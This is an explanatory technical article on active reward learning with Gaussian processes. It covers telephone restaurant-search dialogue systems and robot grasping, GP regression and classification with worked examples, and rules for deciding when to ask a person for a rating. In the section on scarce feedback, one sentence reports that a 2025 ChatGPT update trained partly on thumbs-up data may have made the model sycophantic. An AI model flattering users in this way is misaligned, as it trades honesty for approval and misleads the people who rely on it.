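# Active reward learning with a Gaussian process: deciding when to ask a person for feedback

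## What active reward learning is and why feedback is scarce

Active reward learning is a way of training a machine by trial and error when only a person can tell whether a trial went well. The machine fits a statistical model to the ratings people have already given, uses the model's predictions to grade most new trials, and asks a person to rate the rest. Much of the research uses a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions, as the model. A GP is useful here because each prediction comes with a variance, which measures how far off the prediction might be. The machine can then ask about only the trials where the variance is high.

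Active reward learning is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. One example is a telephone service for finding restaurants, which Su, Gašić and colleagues trained at the University of Cambridge and described in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016). The service covers about 150 restaurants in the city. A caller can narrow the search by food type, area and price range, then ask for a phone number, an address or a postcode. In one recorded call, the caller wanted European food, heard the name of a hotel bistro, asked for its address and phone number, and said goodbye.

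The service chooses each action using a rule called its *policy*. At each turn, the policy takes an estimate of what the caller wants, since the speech recogniser mishears, and selects an action, such as asking which part of town the caller prefers or offering a restaurant. One complete call is an *episode*. Su and colleagues subtracted one point for every turn, to encourage short calls, and added 20 points at the end if the call had succeeded. Over many calls, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that tend to lead to high totals.

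A six-turn call is therefore worth either 14 points or minus 6. The machine can count the turns, but it can't determine whether the 20 points are due, because the caller's goal is "frequently known only to the user" (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018, *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*). A caller who wanted a burger may leave much the same transcript as one who settled for a burger because the line garbled everything else.

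For years researchers avoided this difficulty by training on a simulated caller, a program whose goal they knew. Conventional algorithms needed about 100,000 calls to train a policy of this kind, so nobody trained one on people. Then Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), tried a much faster learning algorithm on live callers. After 680 calls their policy did about as well, by the callers' own ratings, as one trained on the simulator. This made training on people practical, but researchers no longer had a record of the caller's goal.

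### Two sources of reward, and what is wrong with each

One source of feedback is a check against a preset task. Researchers pay people to call the service and give each caller an assignment, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. A program then compares what the service supplied with what the assignment required. Researchers call the result *objective* success. It can't be measured for members of the public, because they call without an assignment. The program also records a failure if a paid caller forgets to ask for the phone number, even if the service answered every question the caller asked.

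The other source is the caller's own verdict, or *subjective* success. In the 2011 trial, callers pressed 1 at the end of the call if they thought they had completed the task and 0 if not. Over 24 days, 252 people made 2,960 rated calls, and Gašić and colleagues compared the ratings with the objective check. Callers pressed 1 in 94% of the calls where the service had supplied everything on the assignment, and in 57% of the calls where it had not. So out of every 100 calls, about 26 were incomplete but rated a success, and only about 3 were complete but rated a failure.

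Callers' ratings also become much worse at exposing failures as the service improves, because the remaining failures are subtler. When the policy acted at random, its failures were obvious, and callers rated only 26% of the incomplete calls as successful. With the simulator-trained policy, which behaved sensibly throughout, they rated 68% as successful.

Some of these "errors" may not be errors. A caller who forgot to ask for the postcode, but got everything they did ask for, has not obviously given a wrong answer by pressing 1. Gašić and colleagues say that neither measure is fully accurate, since both depend on callers following instructions. Callers may also knowingly give inaccurate ratings. Su and colleagues mention paid callers who worry that a bad rating will affect their payment, and members of the public who do not like to be impolite. Many real users give no rating because they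 hang up once they have the information.

Gašić and colleagues tested how much a wrong reward matters on the simulator, where they could control the errors. Corrupting what the service heard, at random error rates of up to 50%, reduced its success rate only a little. Giving it the wrong reward 30% of the time, which is roughly how often the two measures disagreed in the live calls, reduced its success rate far more.

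Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), worked around this by learning only from calls where the caller's rating and the objective check agreed. They kept 1,081 of 1,274 calls, and the learning ran smoothly. The filter doesn't work for a service in public use, though, because it still needs the assignment. Another option is to train a success predictor in advance on simulated calls, but a simulator is expensive to build and only roughly resembles real callers. Simulated callers mostly continue a failing call until the 30-turn limit, while real callers give up as soon as they lose patience.

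Robot grasping has the same problem. Engineers have devised many formulas for a good grip, but grasps that satisfy them turn out worse than grasps that people teach by moving the robot's hand themselves. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues wanted a robot hand to learn to grasp objects. When they wrote a simple reward based on the total force at the fingertips, the robot learned to lift a box but tilted it on the way up. Teaching by demonstration has limits too, since some skills (their example is throwing a basketball) are hard to demonstrate through a robot's body. It is easier to watch a grasp and say how good it was, so they asked the person to do only that.

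Feedback is still scarce, even though millions of people now talk to software every day. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside every response, and found that users pressed one on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. In the chat data behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback, because satisfied users often just leave. The ratings users do give can also be misleading. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an April 2025 update of ChatGPT, and later wrote that this change, combined with several others, may have helped make the model sycophantic, or too eager to please.

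### The loop

In active reward learning, people's ratings are the only available evidence of success, and the system tries to learn as much as possible from a small number of them. For the restaurant service, one round works as follows.

1. The service takes a call and follows its current policy from greeting to goodbye.
2. A program condenses the call into a fixed-length list of numbers, the *episode representation*. The *reward model*, which is the GP, compares this list with those of calls that people have already rated, and produces a predicted rating and a measure of its uncertainty.
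3. If the prediction is confident enough, the caller hears no question. Otherwise the service asks whether the call was a success.
4. If the caller answers, the service adds the call and the answer to the reward model's data and updates the model.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy. The reward comes from the caller's answer if there is one, and otherwise from the model's own verdict, the *predicted label*.

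At the start the reward model has no data, so the service asks nearly everybody for a rating. It asks less often as ratings accumulate, until the learning becomes what Su and colleagues call "essentially unsupervised".

The policy and the reward model depend on each other. Daniel and colleagues point out that a reward model fitted only to a beginner's attempts would have no good attempts in its data, so it could not be trusted to identify one. The model therefore needs examples from a better policy, but the policy improves only if the model's rewards are roughly right. The two must be learned together, and an early batch of ratings is not enough.

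Su and colleagues call active learning, step 3, "not an essential component" of their system, though a highly desirable one. A service that questioned every caller could still fit a useful reward model, because the model allows for *feedback noise*, the random variation in people's answers. This keeps one careless rating from dominating its predictions about similar calls. Step 3 reduces how often callers are questioned by using *model uncertainty*, the uncertainty in the model's predictions that more ratings can reduce, to decide when to ask.

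### Questions against episodes

The method has to balance the number of questions people answer against the number of episodes the policy needs before it works well. The questions, with the annoyance and expense they bring, are the *supervision burden*. A policy that needs few episodes has high *sample efficiency*. (The reward model has its own sample efficiency, measured in ratings.) The number of episodes matters because each early one is a bad phone call for somebody. In the 2011 trial, one caller asked whether a pub allowed children, and the service gave the pub's phone number. Later in the same call, the service said that the caller was looking for a French restaurant.

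Asking for fewer ratings can increase the number of episodes needed for training. A reward model with fewer ratings makes more mistakes, and a mistaken reward can be worse than none because it pushes the policy towards behaviour that failed, which later calls then have to correct. When Gašić and colleagues retrained a policy on recorded calls from their trial, training on the 1,362 calls where the rating and the check agreed gave a better policy than training on all 1,952. Keeping only the calls where the two agree makes the rewards more accurate but requires more calls. In the 2016 experiments, it took about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones.

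Asking selectively is worthwhile only because some ratings save more episodes than others. If a call closely resembles fifty that people have already rated, another rating adds almost no information, and skipping it adds almost no episodes to training. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the potential gain with an artificial data set of 400 points in two classes. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels got 70% of the points right, while one trained on 30 labels chosen where it was least certain got 90%. The gap after 30 labels was smaller on the real task of telling baseball articles from hockey articles, at 73% against 81%. Both examples assume that the labels are correct, which is a much less safe assumption when they come from callers who are about to hang up.

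### Asking now or choosing later

The telephone service can't ask once the call ends, so it must decide whether to ask about each episode as it finishes, without knowing whether the next one would be a better use of a question. Settles calls this *stream-based* active learning. The robot keeps a record of its past grasps, and the expert is standing nearby, so it can rank the stored episodes by how useful a rating of each would be and ask about the best candidate. This is *pool-based* active learning. Unlike the telephone service, the robot has to repeat the chosen grasp for the expert to see, so every question also requires another run.

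Both systems ask only about things that really happened. A learner can also invent examples to ask about, but Settles describes an early attempt with handwritten characters in which many of the learner's invented images contained no symbol that the people labelling them could recognise. A robot that invented a grasp might likewise ask about one that no hand could perform.

### Origins

Machine-learning researchers were already using GPs to choose which examples to have labelled when Kapoor, Grauman and colleagues applied the idea to image recognition in *Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Object Categorization* (2007). They trained GP classifiers to recognise objects in photographs and requested labels for the pictures whose category was most uncertain. Daniel and colleagues brought GP reward learning to robots in 2014, and their journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel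 Acquisition Function* (2015), proposed a new score for ranking possible questions. In 2016 Su and colleagues applied the approach to a telephone dialogue system, citing Kapoor's work for the idea of asking only when the GP is uncertain. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues had a robot show a person two attempts and ask which was better, on the grounds that people find it hard to give a single attempt a numerical score.

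## Building a Gaussian-process model of a person's judgement

A common way to build a reward model is to pick a formula with adjustable coefficients, such as a straight line, and find the coefficients that best fit the ratings. A Gaussian process instead starts with a very wide range of possible functions and narrows the range as ratings come in. The spread of the remaining functions' predictions for an episode measures the model's uncertainty, which is low when the predictions are close together.

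In the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define a Gaussian process (GP) as a family of random variables, any finite selection of which follows a joint Gaussian distribution. In a reward model, each variable is the value a person would put on one possible episode. Each value follows a bell curve, and any two values have a correlation, so a rating of one grasp also changes the prediction for similar grasps.

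### The prior and the kernel

The *prior* is the distribution before anybody has rated anything. The robot and the dialogue system both use a prior with a mean of zero. The robot's model therefore predicts 0 for a grasp unlike any it has data on, which is a middling rating because the expert gave ratings between −1000 and 1000.

The rest of the prior is the *kernel*, a function that sets how strongly the values of two episodes should agree. Both systems use the squared exponential kernel:

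$$k(x,x') = p^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between the two episodes' lists of numbers. The amplitude $p$ controls how far values typically stray from zero. The length scale $\ell$ is roughly how far apart two episodes must be before their values can differ much. The correlation between two episodes is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three. A rating is informative only about near copies of the episode if the length scale is short, but it also affects predictions for episodes that have little in common with it if the length scale is long.

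### From ratings to predictions

Suppose a person has rated $n$ episodes, and each rating equals the episode's true value plus random Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The prediction for a new episode $x_*$ is then a bell curve, called the *posterior*, with this mean and variance:

$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,y$$

$$\sigma_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,k_*$$

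The list $y$ holds the ratings. The matrix $K$ holds the kernel value for every pair of rated episodes, and $k_*$ holds the kernel values between the new episode and each rated one. Adding $\sigma_n^2 I$ to $K$ adds the noise variance to its diagonal. The mean is a weighted sum of the ratings, in which similar episodes usually count for more and the inverse matrix keeps near-duplicates from being counted twice. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction in uncertainty from the rated episodes.

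An example with two ratings can be worked by hand. Each episode is a single number, the amplitude and length scale are both 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. A person gives +1 to the episode at 0 and −1 to the episode at 2. The kernel value between the two episodes is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, so the table with noise has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.135 elsewhere. Multiplying its inverse by the ratings gives weights of 1.037 and −1.037.

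An episode at 1 has a kernel value of 0.607 with both rated episodes, so their contributions cancel and the predicted mean is 0. An episode at 0.1 has kernel values of 0.995 and 0.164, so its predicted mean is 1.037 × 0.995 − 1.037 × 0.164, or about 0.86. The table below adds an episode at 5, far from both ratings, and shows what would happen if the person had given +1 both times.

| Episode at | Mean, ratings +1 and −1 | Mean, ratings +1 and +1 | Variance in both cases |
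|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The variance is the same in both cases because its formula does not include $y$. As Rasmussen and Williams point out, the variance depends only on the inputs, which here are the episodes the person rated. A system can therefore calculate how much a rating would reduce its uncertainty before anyone gives the rating. The drawback is that contradictory ratings do not raise the variance. If one person likes a grasp and another dislikes a near copy, the variance is the same as if they had agreed. This holds only while the kernel settings stay fixed, but in practice both systems keep re-estimating them from the ratings.

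### What the noise term does

The model treats part of each surprising rating as noise, so the curve of predicted means doesn't pass exactly through every rating. It would if the model assumed no noise. In the example above, the predicted mean at 0 is 0.90, although the person gave that episode a 1.

The noise term also separates feedback noise from model uncertainty. With the settings above, one rating of an episode reduces the variance of its value from 1 to 0.09, and ten ratings of the same episode reduce it to 0.01. The next rating would still scatter around the episode's true value with a variance of 0.1, however many ratings came before.

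For this to work, the noise must apply only to an observation paired with itself. Rasmussen and Williams write it with a symbol that equals 1 when the two observations are the same and 0 otherwise. They add that two different observations give 0 even if their inputs match, so two callers whose calls produce identical numbers still have separate noise.

Su and colleagues' formula for the dialogue system leaves this condition out and adds $\sigma_n^2$ to the kernel for every pair of calls. Read literally, that would describe an unknown offset common to all calls. In the two-rating example, it would remove the noise, and the curve would run through both ratings. They call the term a "white noise kernel", which by definition is zero between different observations, so the formula is probably shorthand.

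### Yes-or-no answers

The formulas above suit the robot, whose expert gives a number. Callers to the restaurant service answer only yes or no, and a bell curve describes such answers poorly. One shortcut is to code the answers as +1 and −1 and use the same formulas. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) calls this label regression and notes that Kapoor and colleagues used it for their photographs. Its weakness is that the output is not a proper probability.

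Su and colleagues instead used the GP to model a *latent function* $f$, a hidden score that can take any value. A fixed S-shaped curve, the *probit* $\Phi(f)$, converts the score into a probability of success. It gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $f$, so a score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 1 gives 84% and a score of −2 gives 2%.

This makes the calculation harder. When the noise is Gaussian, each rating multiplies one bell curve by another, and the product is also a bell curve. A yes multiplies the bell curve by an S-curve, which cuts away most of one side and leaves a lopsided shape. With $n$ answers, $n$ S-curves act on $n$ correlated scores, and the result has no exact formula.

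*Expectation propagation* replaces each S-curve with a bell-shaped stand-in, so that the whole product is Gaussian again. The algorithm improves the stand-ins one at a time:

1. Remove the stand-in for one answer.
2. Put the true S-curve in its place, and compute the mean and variance of that call's score.
3. Choose a new stand-in that gives the same mean and variance.
4. Move to the next answer, and keep going round until nothing changes.

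Nickisch and Rasmussen compared several such approximations with slow but accurate sampling, and concluded that expectation propagation is almost always the best choice unless computing time is very short. In one two-point example, its mismatch with the exact answer was 0.118, equal to that of the best possible bell curve, compared with 0.557 for the simpler Laplace method and 3.546 for a variational method. The rounds of expectation propagation are not guaranteed to settle down in general, though they always did in their tests.

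The last step is to turn the score's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ into a probability of success. Using $\Phi(\mu)$ would ignore the uncertainty. Averaging $\Phi(f)$ over all plausible scores gives

$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

The 1 under the root comes from the probit curve, which gives the probability that the score plus standard Gaussian noise is positive. A mean score of 1.5 gives a probability of 93% if the variance is zero and 77% if the variance is 3. The same probability can therefore come from a moderate mean score with low variance or a higher one with high variance.

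A special case shows how the model handles careless answers. If the amplitude is 1, there is no extra noise term, and several calls have identical representations, then after $n$ answers of yes and none of no, the exact probability that the next such caller says yes is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. One yes gives 67% (expectation propagation gives 66.8%), and five give 86%. If the sixth caller then presses no by mistake, the probability falls to 75%. With a larger amplitude, a single answer moves the probability further from 50%. At an amplitude of 2, one yes gives 80%.

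Two properties of the numerical model change when the answers are yes or no. First, the variance of the score depends on what people said. In the special case, two yeses leave a variance of 0.56, while a yes and a no leave 0.45, because contradictory answers are good evidence that the score is near zero. Second, the separate noise term $\sigma_n^2$ becomes redundant, because the probit curve already contains noise and adding more has exactly the same effect on predictions as reducing the amplitude. The probit curve and the fitted amplitude together protect the system from inconsistent callers, although Su and colleagues credit their noise model with this protection.

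### A scale or a yes-or-no question

Daniel and colleagues chose numerical ratings because they carry more information than a yes or no, which conveys at most one bit. They cite a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller, which estimated that people can distinguish about 3 to 15 levels of a stimulus that varies in one respect, or 1.6 to 3.9 bits. A person can also use numbers to show how strong a preference is, for example that one grasp is slightly better than another and a third is hopeless.

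The case for a continuous scale over a few labelled categories is weaker. Daniel and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which people did better with a scale, but the difference was not significant. If Miller's range applies to grasps, nobody can distinguish most of the 2,000 points on the expert's scale, and the noise term has to absorb the excess precision. Daniel and colleagues fitted a probabilistic model because people's ratings are noisy, but the model assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere on the scale. That cannot be quite right near the ends, since a grasp worth 990 has little room for an overestimate.

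A yes-or-no question is easier to answer, which matters more when members of the public are answering by phone. It can also be precise. Su and colleagues asked, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?", so that callers would judge the policy and ignore the fluency of the synthetic replies. A GP can also learn from comparisons between two episodes by applying a similar S-curve to the difference between their scores.

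### Turning an episode into numbers

The kernel needs a distance between episodes, so each episode must be converted to a list of numbers of the same length. The choice of these numbers determines what the model can learn. If a good episode and a bad one produce the same numbers, the model predicts the same rating for both and treats the difference between their actual ratings as noise.

Daniel and colleagues assumed that an engineer already knows which features matter. For grasping, they used the force at each fingertip, calculated from the torques in the finger joints. The robot had no camera image and no information about where its fingers touched the object. These few features are more practical than the hand's 15 joint settings because a few ratings cover the space of forces fairly well, and similar forces mean roughly the same thing for objects of different shapes. They later used a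 reward model fitted to grasps of a box to teach the robot to pick up a pestle, without collecting new ratings.

They also tested predicting ratings directly from the controller's 100 settings on a simulated arm. After 50 ratings this approach had not found a good solution, and the version with features did significantly better. The two versions differed in their learning algorithms as well as their inputs, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the features.

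Phone calls have no obvious equivalent of fingertip forces, and they vary in length. Su and colleagues described each turn of a call with 74 numbers:

- 21 indicate the type of the caller's most likely utterance, such as a request or a confirmation.
- 38 summarise what the service believes about the caller's wishes.
- 14 indicate the type of action the service took.
- 1 gives the turn number as a share of the 30-turn limit.

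A fuller version used 617 numbers, including the probability of every food type, area and price range. Su's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (2018), explains how the short version replaces each set of probabilities with its normalised entropy, a single number that is 0 when one value is certain and 1 when all values are equally likely. If the service gives "cheap" a probability of 80% and the other two price ranges 10% each, the entropy is 0.58.

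The short version does not mention any particular food or area, so it can be used for services other than restaurant search. This also means that it records how sure the service was, but not what it was sure of. If the service is certain that the caller wants Korean food, the entropy is the same whether it is right or wrong. The model has to detect the mistake from its consequences, such as the caller repeating a request. In tests on simulated calls, a network that used the 617 numbers predicted success only slightly better than one that used the 74.

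The dialogue system next condenses the whole call into one list of numbers using an *encoder-decoder*, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress a call and reconstruct it. Averaging the numbers over the turns would be simplest, but the system doesn't do this because, in Su's tests on simulated calls, a network given such averages predicted success less well than one that processed the turns in order.

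The encoder consists of two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence step by step and carry information forward. One reads the call from the first turn to the last, and the other reads it backwards. Each produces 32 numbers per turn. Joining the two outputs gives 64 numbers per turn, and averaging these over the call gives the episode representation. The decoder, a third LSTM, receives only these 64 averages and reconstructs the original 74 numbers for every turn. Training adjusts all three networks to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction. It requires no labels for whether a call succeeded, because the target is the call itself.

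Su and colleagues trained these networks on 8,565 calls that paid callers had made to the restaurant service in earlier trials. The policy and the GP started untrained, but the encoder had already processed at least ten times as many calls as the 500 to 850 used to train each new policy, all about the same restaurants. This qualifies the statement that the system learns the policy and the reward model "from scratch", since a company launching a new service would not have such an archive. Su and colleagues are accurate in their narrower claim that the method needs no large collection of *labelled* calls.

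In 2018, Su and colleagues compared this unsupervised representation with a supervised one. To produce the supervised one, they trained a network to predict success on 1,000 simulated calls with known outcomes, and took the 32 numbers in its hidden layer after the last turn. When they plotted the calls in two dimensions, the supervised representation separated successes from failures cleanly. In the unsupervised one, the most prominent pattern was call length, and failures were scattered among the successes.

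The clean separation is partly due to the simulator, in which failed calls mostly ran to the turn limit. The two versions performed much more alike in live training, where Su and colleagues trained three policies with each, on about 350 calls per policy. Both versions passed 80% success, as rated by the callers, after about 200 calls. The supervised version was slightly ahead during learning, but the two differed little after 300 calls. Su and colleagues chose the unsupervised version for their other experiments because it can learn from real calls without labels.

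The result suggests that labels are not essential for a usable representation, though three policies per version are too few to rule out a modest difference. The dominance of call length is a reason for caution because the kernel uses one length scale for all 64 numbers, so the features that vary most have the most influence on which calls count as similar. If call length varies most, the kernel can treat a long call that eventually succeeded as similar to long calls that failed.

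### Fitting the kernel settings

The amplitude, length scale and noise variance also have to come from somewhere. Both systems estimate them from the ratings. The dialogue system looks for the values with the highest *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the model would have given to the observed ratings in advance. For numerical ratings its logarithm is

$$\log p(y\mid X) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac12 \log\left|K+\sigma_n^2 I\right| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

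The first term of the log marginal likelihood measures how well the settings fit the ratings. The second penalises flexible settings, which spread their probability over many possible sets of ratings and so assign less to each. The third is the same for all settings. For yes-or-no answers, expectation propagation approximates the log marginal likelihood.

Rasmussen and Williams illustrate the method with data generated using a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they set the length scale to 0.3, the best-fitting noise level fell almost to zero, and the model fitted every small wobble as a real change in the function. When they set it to 3, the noise level rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the real variation as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the correct settings than for either of these.

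Sources disagree somewhat about how far this protects against overfitting. Rasmussen's lecture slides, *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (2022), list as a key concept that "Occam's razor is automatic and avoids overfitting". A blog post, *Rasmussen and Williams never said that Gaussian processes resolve the problem of overfitting* (2018), disputes the general idea that GPs are immune, arguing that Bayesian methods avoid overfitting by design only when judged on cases drawn from their own prior. Real callers are not drawn from the model's prior. The penalty also does little when there are hardly any ratings.

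In the two-rating example, the marginal likelihood is about 55 times higher for a length scale of 1 than for 5 when the ratings are +1 and −1. When both are +1, it is about 2.5 times higher for 5, since two equal ratings look like evidence that the function is nearly flat. Switching to 5 reduces the variance for the distant episode from 1.00 to 0.34, although nobody has rated anything near it. If a service's first few callers all say yes, the model could likewise understate the uncertainty about kinds of call the service has never handled.

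The search for the best settings can also miss them. Williams shows in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* that the marginal likelihood can have several peaks, so an algorithm that climbs uphill from its starting point, as the dialogue system's does, may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

Su and colleagues guarded against overfitting by refitting less often. For the first 40 calls, the system re-estimated its settings whenever it added a call to the training set, and after that only once every 20 calls. This keeps the settings from shifting with each new answer, but it doesn't help during the first 40 calls, when labels are scarcest. The damage in that period is limited because the service still asks nearly everybody for feedback, so few of the model's own predictions serve as rewards. The robot had even less data. In one trial it received only six ratings from which to estimate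 three settings and the reward itself.

### The cost of more labels

Exact GP calculations become slow as the ratings accumulate. The main step, factorising the $n \times n$ table, takes about $n^3/6$ operations, so doubling the ratings multiplies the work by eight. Neal (1997) put the practical limit at about a thousand cases on the computers of the time. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training examples of a robot arm's movements. Factorising the table for all of them would take about 15 trillion operations, and they used an approximation built on 4,096 of the examples. Expectation propagation adds more computation because it needs several rounds, and fitting the kernel settings repeats the whole calculation for each candidate.

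For the robot and the restaurant service, this computation is trivial on any modern computer. With 150 ratings, one factorisation takes about 560,000 operations. Only episodes that a person has rated enter the table, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of calls the service handles on its own. It becomes impractical for reward models that learn from hundreds of thousands of judgements, which generally use neural networks instead.

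## Deciding after each episode whether to ask

When a call to the restaurant service ends, the service has a few seconds to ask the caller for a rating. By then it has predicted a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the call's hidden score. It needs a rule for deciding from these two numbers whether to bother the caller.

### The confidence threshold

Su and colleagues apply their rule to the predicted probability of success, $p = \Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$. They set a *confidence threshold* λ, and the service asks for a rating if

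$$1-\lambda \le p \le \lambda$$

If $p$ is higher than λ, the service counts the call as a success without asking. If $p$ is lower than 1 − λ, it counts the call as a failure.

The threshold starts at 1, so the service asks everyone, whatever the predicted probability. It falls to 0.85 over the first 50 calls and stays there, so the service then asks only when the predicted probability is between 15% and 85%. Su and colleagues do not describe the shape of the decline or explain why they chose 0.85.

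Since $\Phi(1.04)$ is about 0.85, the final rule amounts to asking when

$$|\mu| < 1.04\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$$

A mean score of 1.1 is enough to skip the question when the variance is 0, but the mean has to be about 2.1 when the variance is 3.

The table below applies the rule to three invented calls. The *familiar* call resembles many rated calls, most of them successes. The *unfamiliar* call has the same mean score but resembles the rated calls only loosely. The *divisive* call is nearly identical to a great many rated calls, and about half of those callers said yes. The last two columns show how each caller's answer would change the prediction for another call just like theirs.

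| Call | μ | σ² | Predicted success | Ask at λ = 0.85? | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.5 | 0.25 | 91% | No | 92% | 84% |
| Unfamiliar | 1.5 | 4 | 75% | Yes | 89% | 32% |
| Divisive | 0.1 | 0.01 | 54.0% | Yes | 54.3% | 53.6% |

The rule sensibly skips the familiar call, where the likely answer would change almost nothing, and asks about the unfamiliar one, where either answer would change the prediction a lot. But it also asks about the divisive call, where any answer would move the prediction by less than half a percentage point.

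A prediction near 50% can come from model uncertainty or from feedback noise, and the confidence threshold does not distinguish between them. The divisive call is an extreme example of feedback noise, since it takes more than 150 ratings of near-identical calls to reduce the variance to 0.01. Milder noise is plausible, since callers in the 2011 trial often rated incomplete calls as successes.

Some of this "noise" may be real differences that the episode representation leaves out, such as whether the service was right that the caller wanted Korean food. The caller knows this, so asking can give the policy a correct reward for that call even if the answer barely improves the reward model.

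### Variance and expected information

Another possible rule is to ask whenever the variance of the score exceeds a cutoff, whatever the mean. With a cutoff of 1, the service would ask about the unfamiliar call and skip the other two. The robot uses such a cutoff for its numerical ratings, where it makes sense because the model assumes equal noise everywhere, so the information in a rating depends only on the variance.

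When answers are yes or no, the decision to ask should depend on the mean as well as the variance. If a call has a mean score of 5 and a variance of 4, its predicted probability of success is 99%. A rule based only on variance would still have the service ask, although the caller is almost sure to say yes.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, calculate the expected information in an answer directly. Their criterion, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), starts with the total uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the part that would remain if the hidden score were known. It measures uncertainty by the entropy $h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. For a GP with a probit curve, the result is approximately

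$$h(p)-\frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right),\qquad C=\sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}}\approx 1.04$$

The criterion is high when each function that fits the ratings so far makes a confident prediction for the call, but the predictions differ. For the unfamiliar call, the total uncertainty is 0.81 bits, of which 0.37 is noise, so an answer should provide 0.44 bits of information. For the divisive call, the total is 0.995 bits and the noise is 0.991, so an answer should provide only about 0.005 bits.

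BALD ranks possible questions, and Houlsby and colleagues used it to pick the best example from a pool. A telephone service that decides after each call whether to ask would need a cutoff instead. The next table uses a cutoff of 0.1 bits and adds the call with a mean of 5 as a *safe bet*.

| Call | Confidence threshold of 0.85 | Variance above 1 | BALD above 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Skip (91%) | Skip (0.25) | Skip (0.05) |
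| Unfamiliar | Ask (75%) | Ask (4) | Ask (0.44) |
| Divisive | Ask (54%) | Skip (0.01) | Skip (0.005) |
| Safe bet | Skip (99%) | Ask (4) | Skip (0.06) |

The confidence threshold is equivalent to a cutoff on $h(p)$ without the subtraction. Houlsby and colleagues tested this criterion under the name maximum entropy sampling. It did poorly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, because it does not separate noise from model uncertainty. On many of their real data sets it did as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those sets contained little noise. Callers' ratings contain a lot of noise, so the artificial set probably better indicates what would happen on the telephone, where Su and colleagues did not try BALD.

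BALD scores a question only by how much the answer is expected to inform the reward model, but the service also needs a reward for the call that has just ended. If the service doesn't ask about the divisive call, it uses the predicted label, which is "success" because 54% is more than half. It would then give 20 points to every call of this type, though callers would rate 46% of them as failures, and the policy would learn that such calls reliably go well. Awarding $20p$ points instead of 20 or 0 would remove this bias on average, without asking the caller.

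### The price of a question

Su and colleagues never put a price on a question, but their threshold implies one. The derivation that follows is not in their papers.

When the service doesn't ask, it uses the more probable verdict, which is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. A wrong verdict misstates the reward by 20 points. If the caller's answer is always right, asking removes this error, so it pays when

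$$20\cdot\min(p,\,1-p) > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of asking, in points. At the edge of the interval, where $p$ is 0.85, the left side is 20 × 0.15, or 3. A threshold of 0.85 therefore prices a question at 3 points. Since each turn of a call costs 1 point, the service treats one question as being as bad as three extra turns. A designer who thought a question no more annoying than any other turn would set λ to 0.95. A λ of 1 makes questions free, so lowering it over the first 50 calls gradually raises the price from 0 to 3.

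By this measure, asking is worth 1.8 points for the familiar call, 5.0 for the unfamiliar call and 9.2 for the divisive one. BALD ranks the divisive call last. The rankings differ because this measure considers only the error in the current reward, while BALD scores a call only by how informative the answer is about other calls.

If the service ignores an answer's value for later calls, it underestimates how useful a question is. The answer about the unfamiliar call would also improve the reward estimates for similar later calls. How much this is worth depends on how many such calls there will be, which the service can only guess.

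Ignoring the possibility of wrong answers has the opposite effect. Suppose callers give the wrong answer 10% of the time and the service treats every answer as correct. Asking then leaves an expected error of 2 points, and a threshold of 0.85 implies a penalty of only 1 point per question. If callers are wrong 20% of the time, asking at the edge of the interval makes the reward less accurate, even if there is no penalty for asking. Also, the model's $p$ predicts what the caller will say, which is not quite the same as whether the call succeeded.

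The harm from a 20-point error in one reward depends on how much the other rewards correct its effect on the policy, and no caller loses 20 points because of it. The figure of 3 is therefore best used to compare settings of λ.

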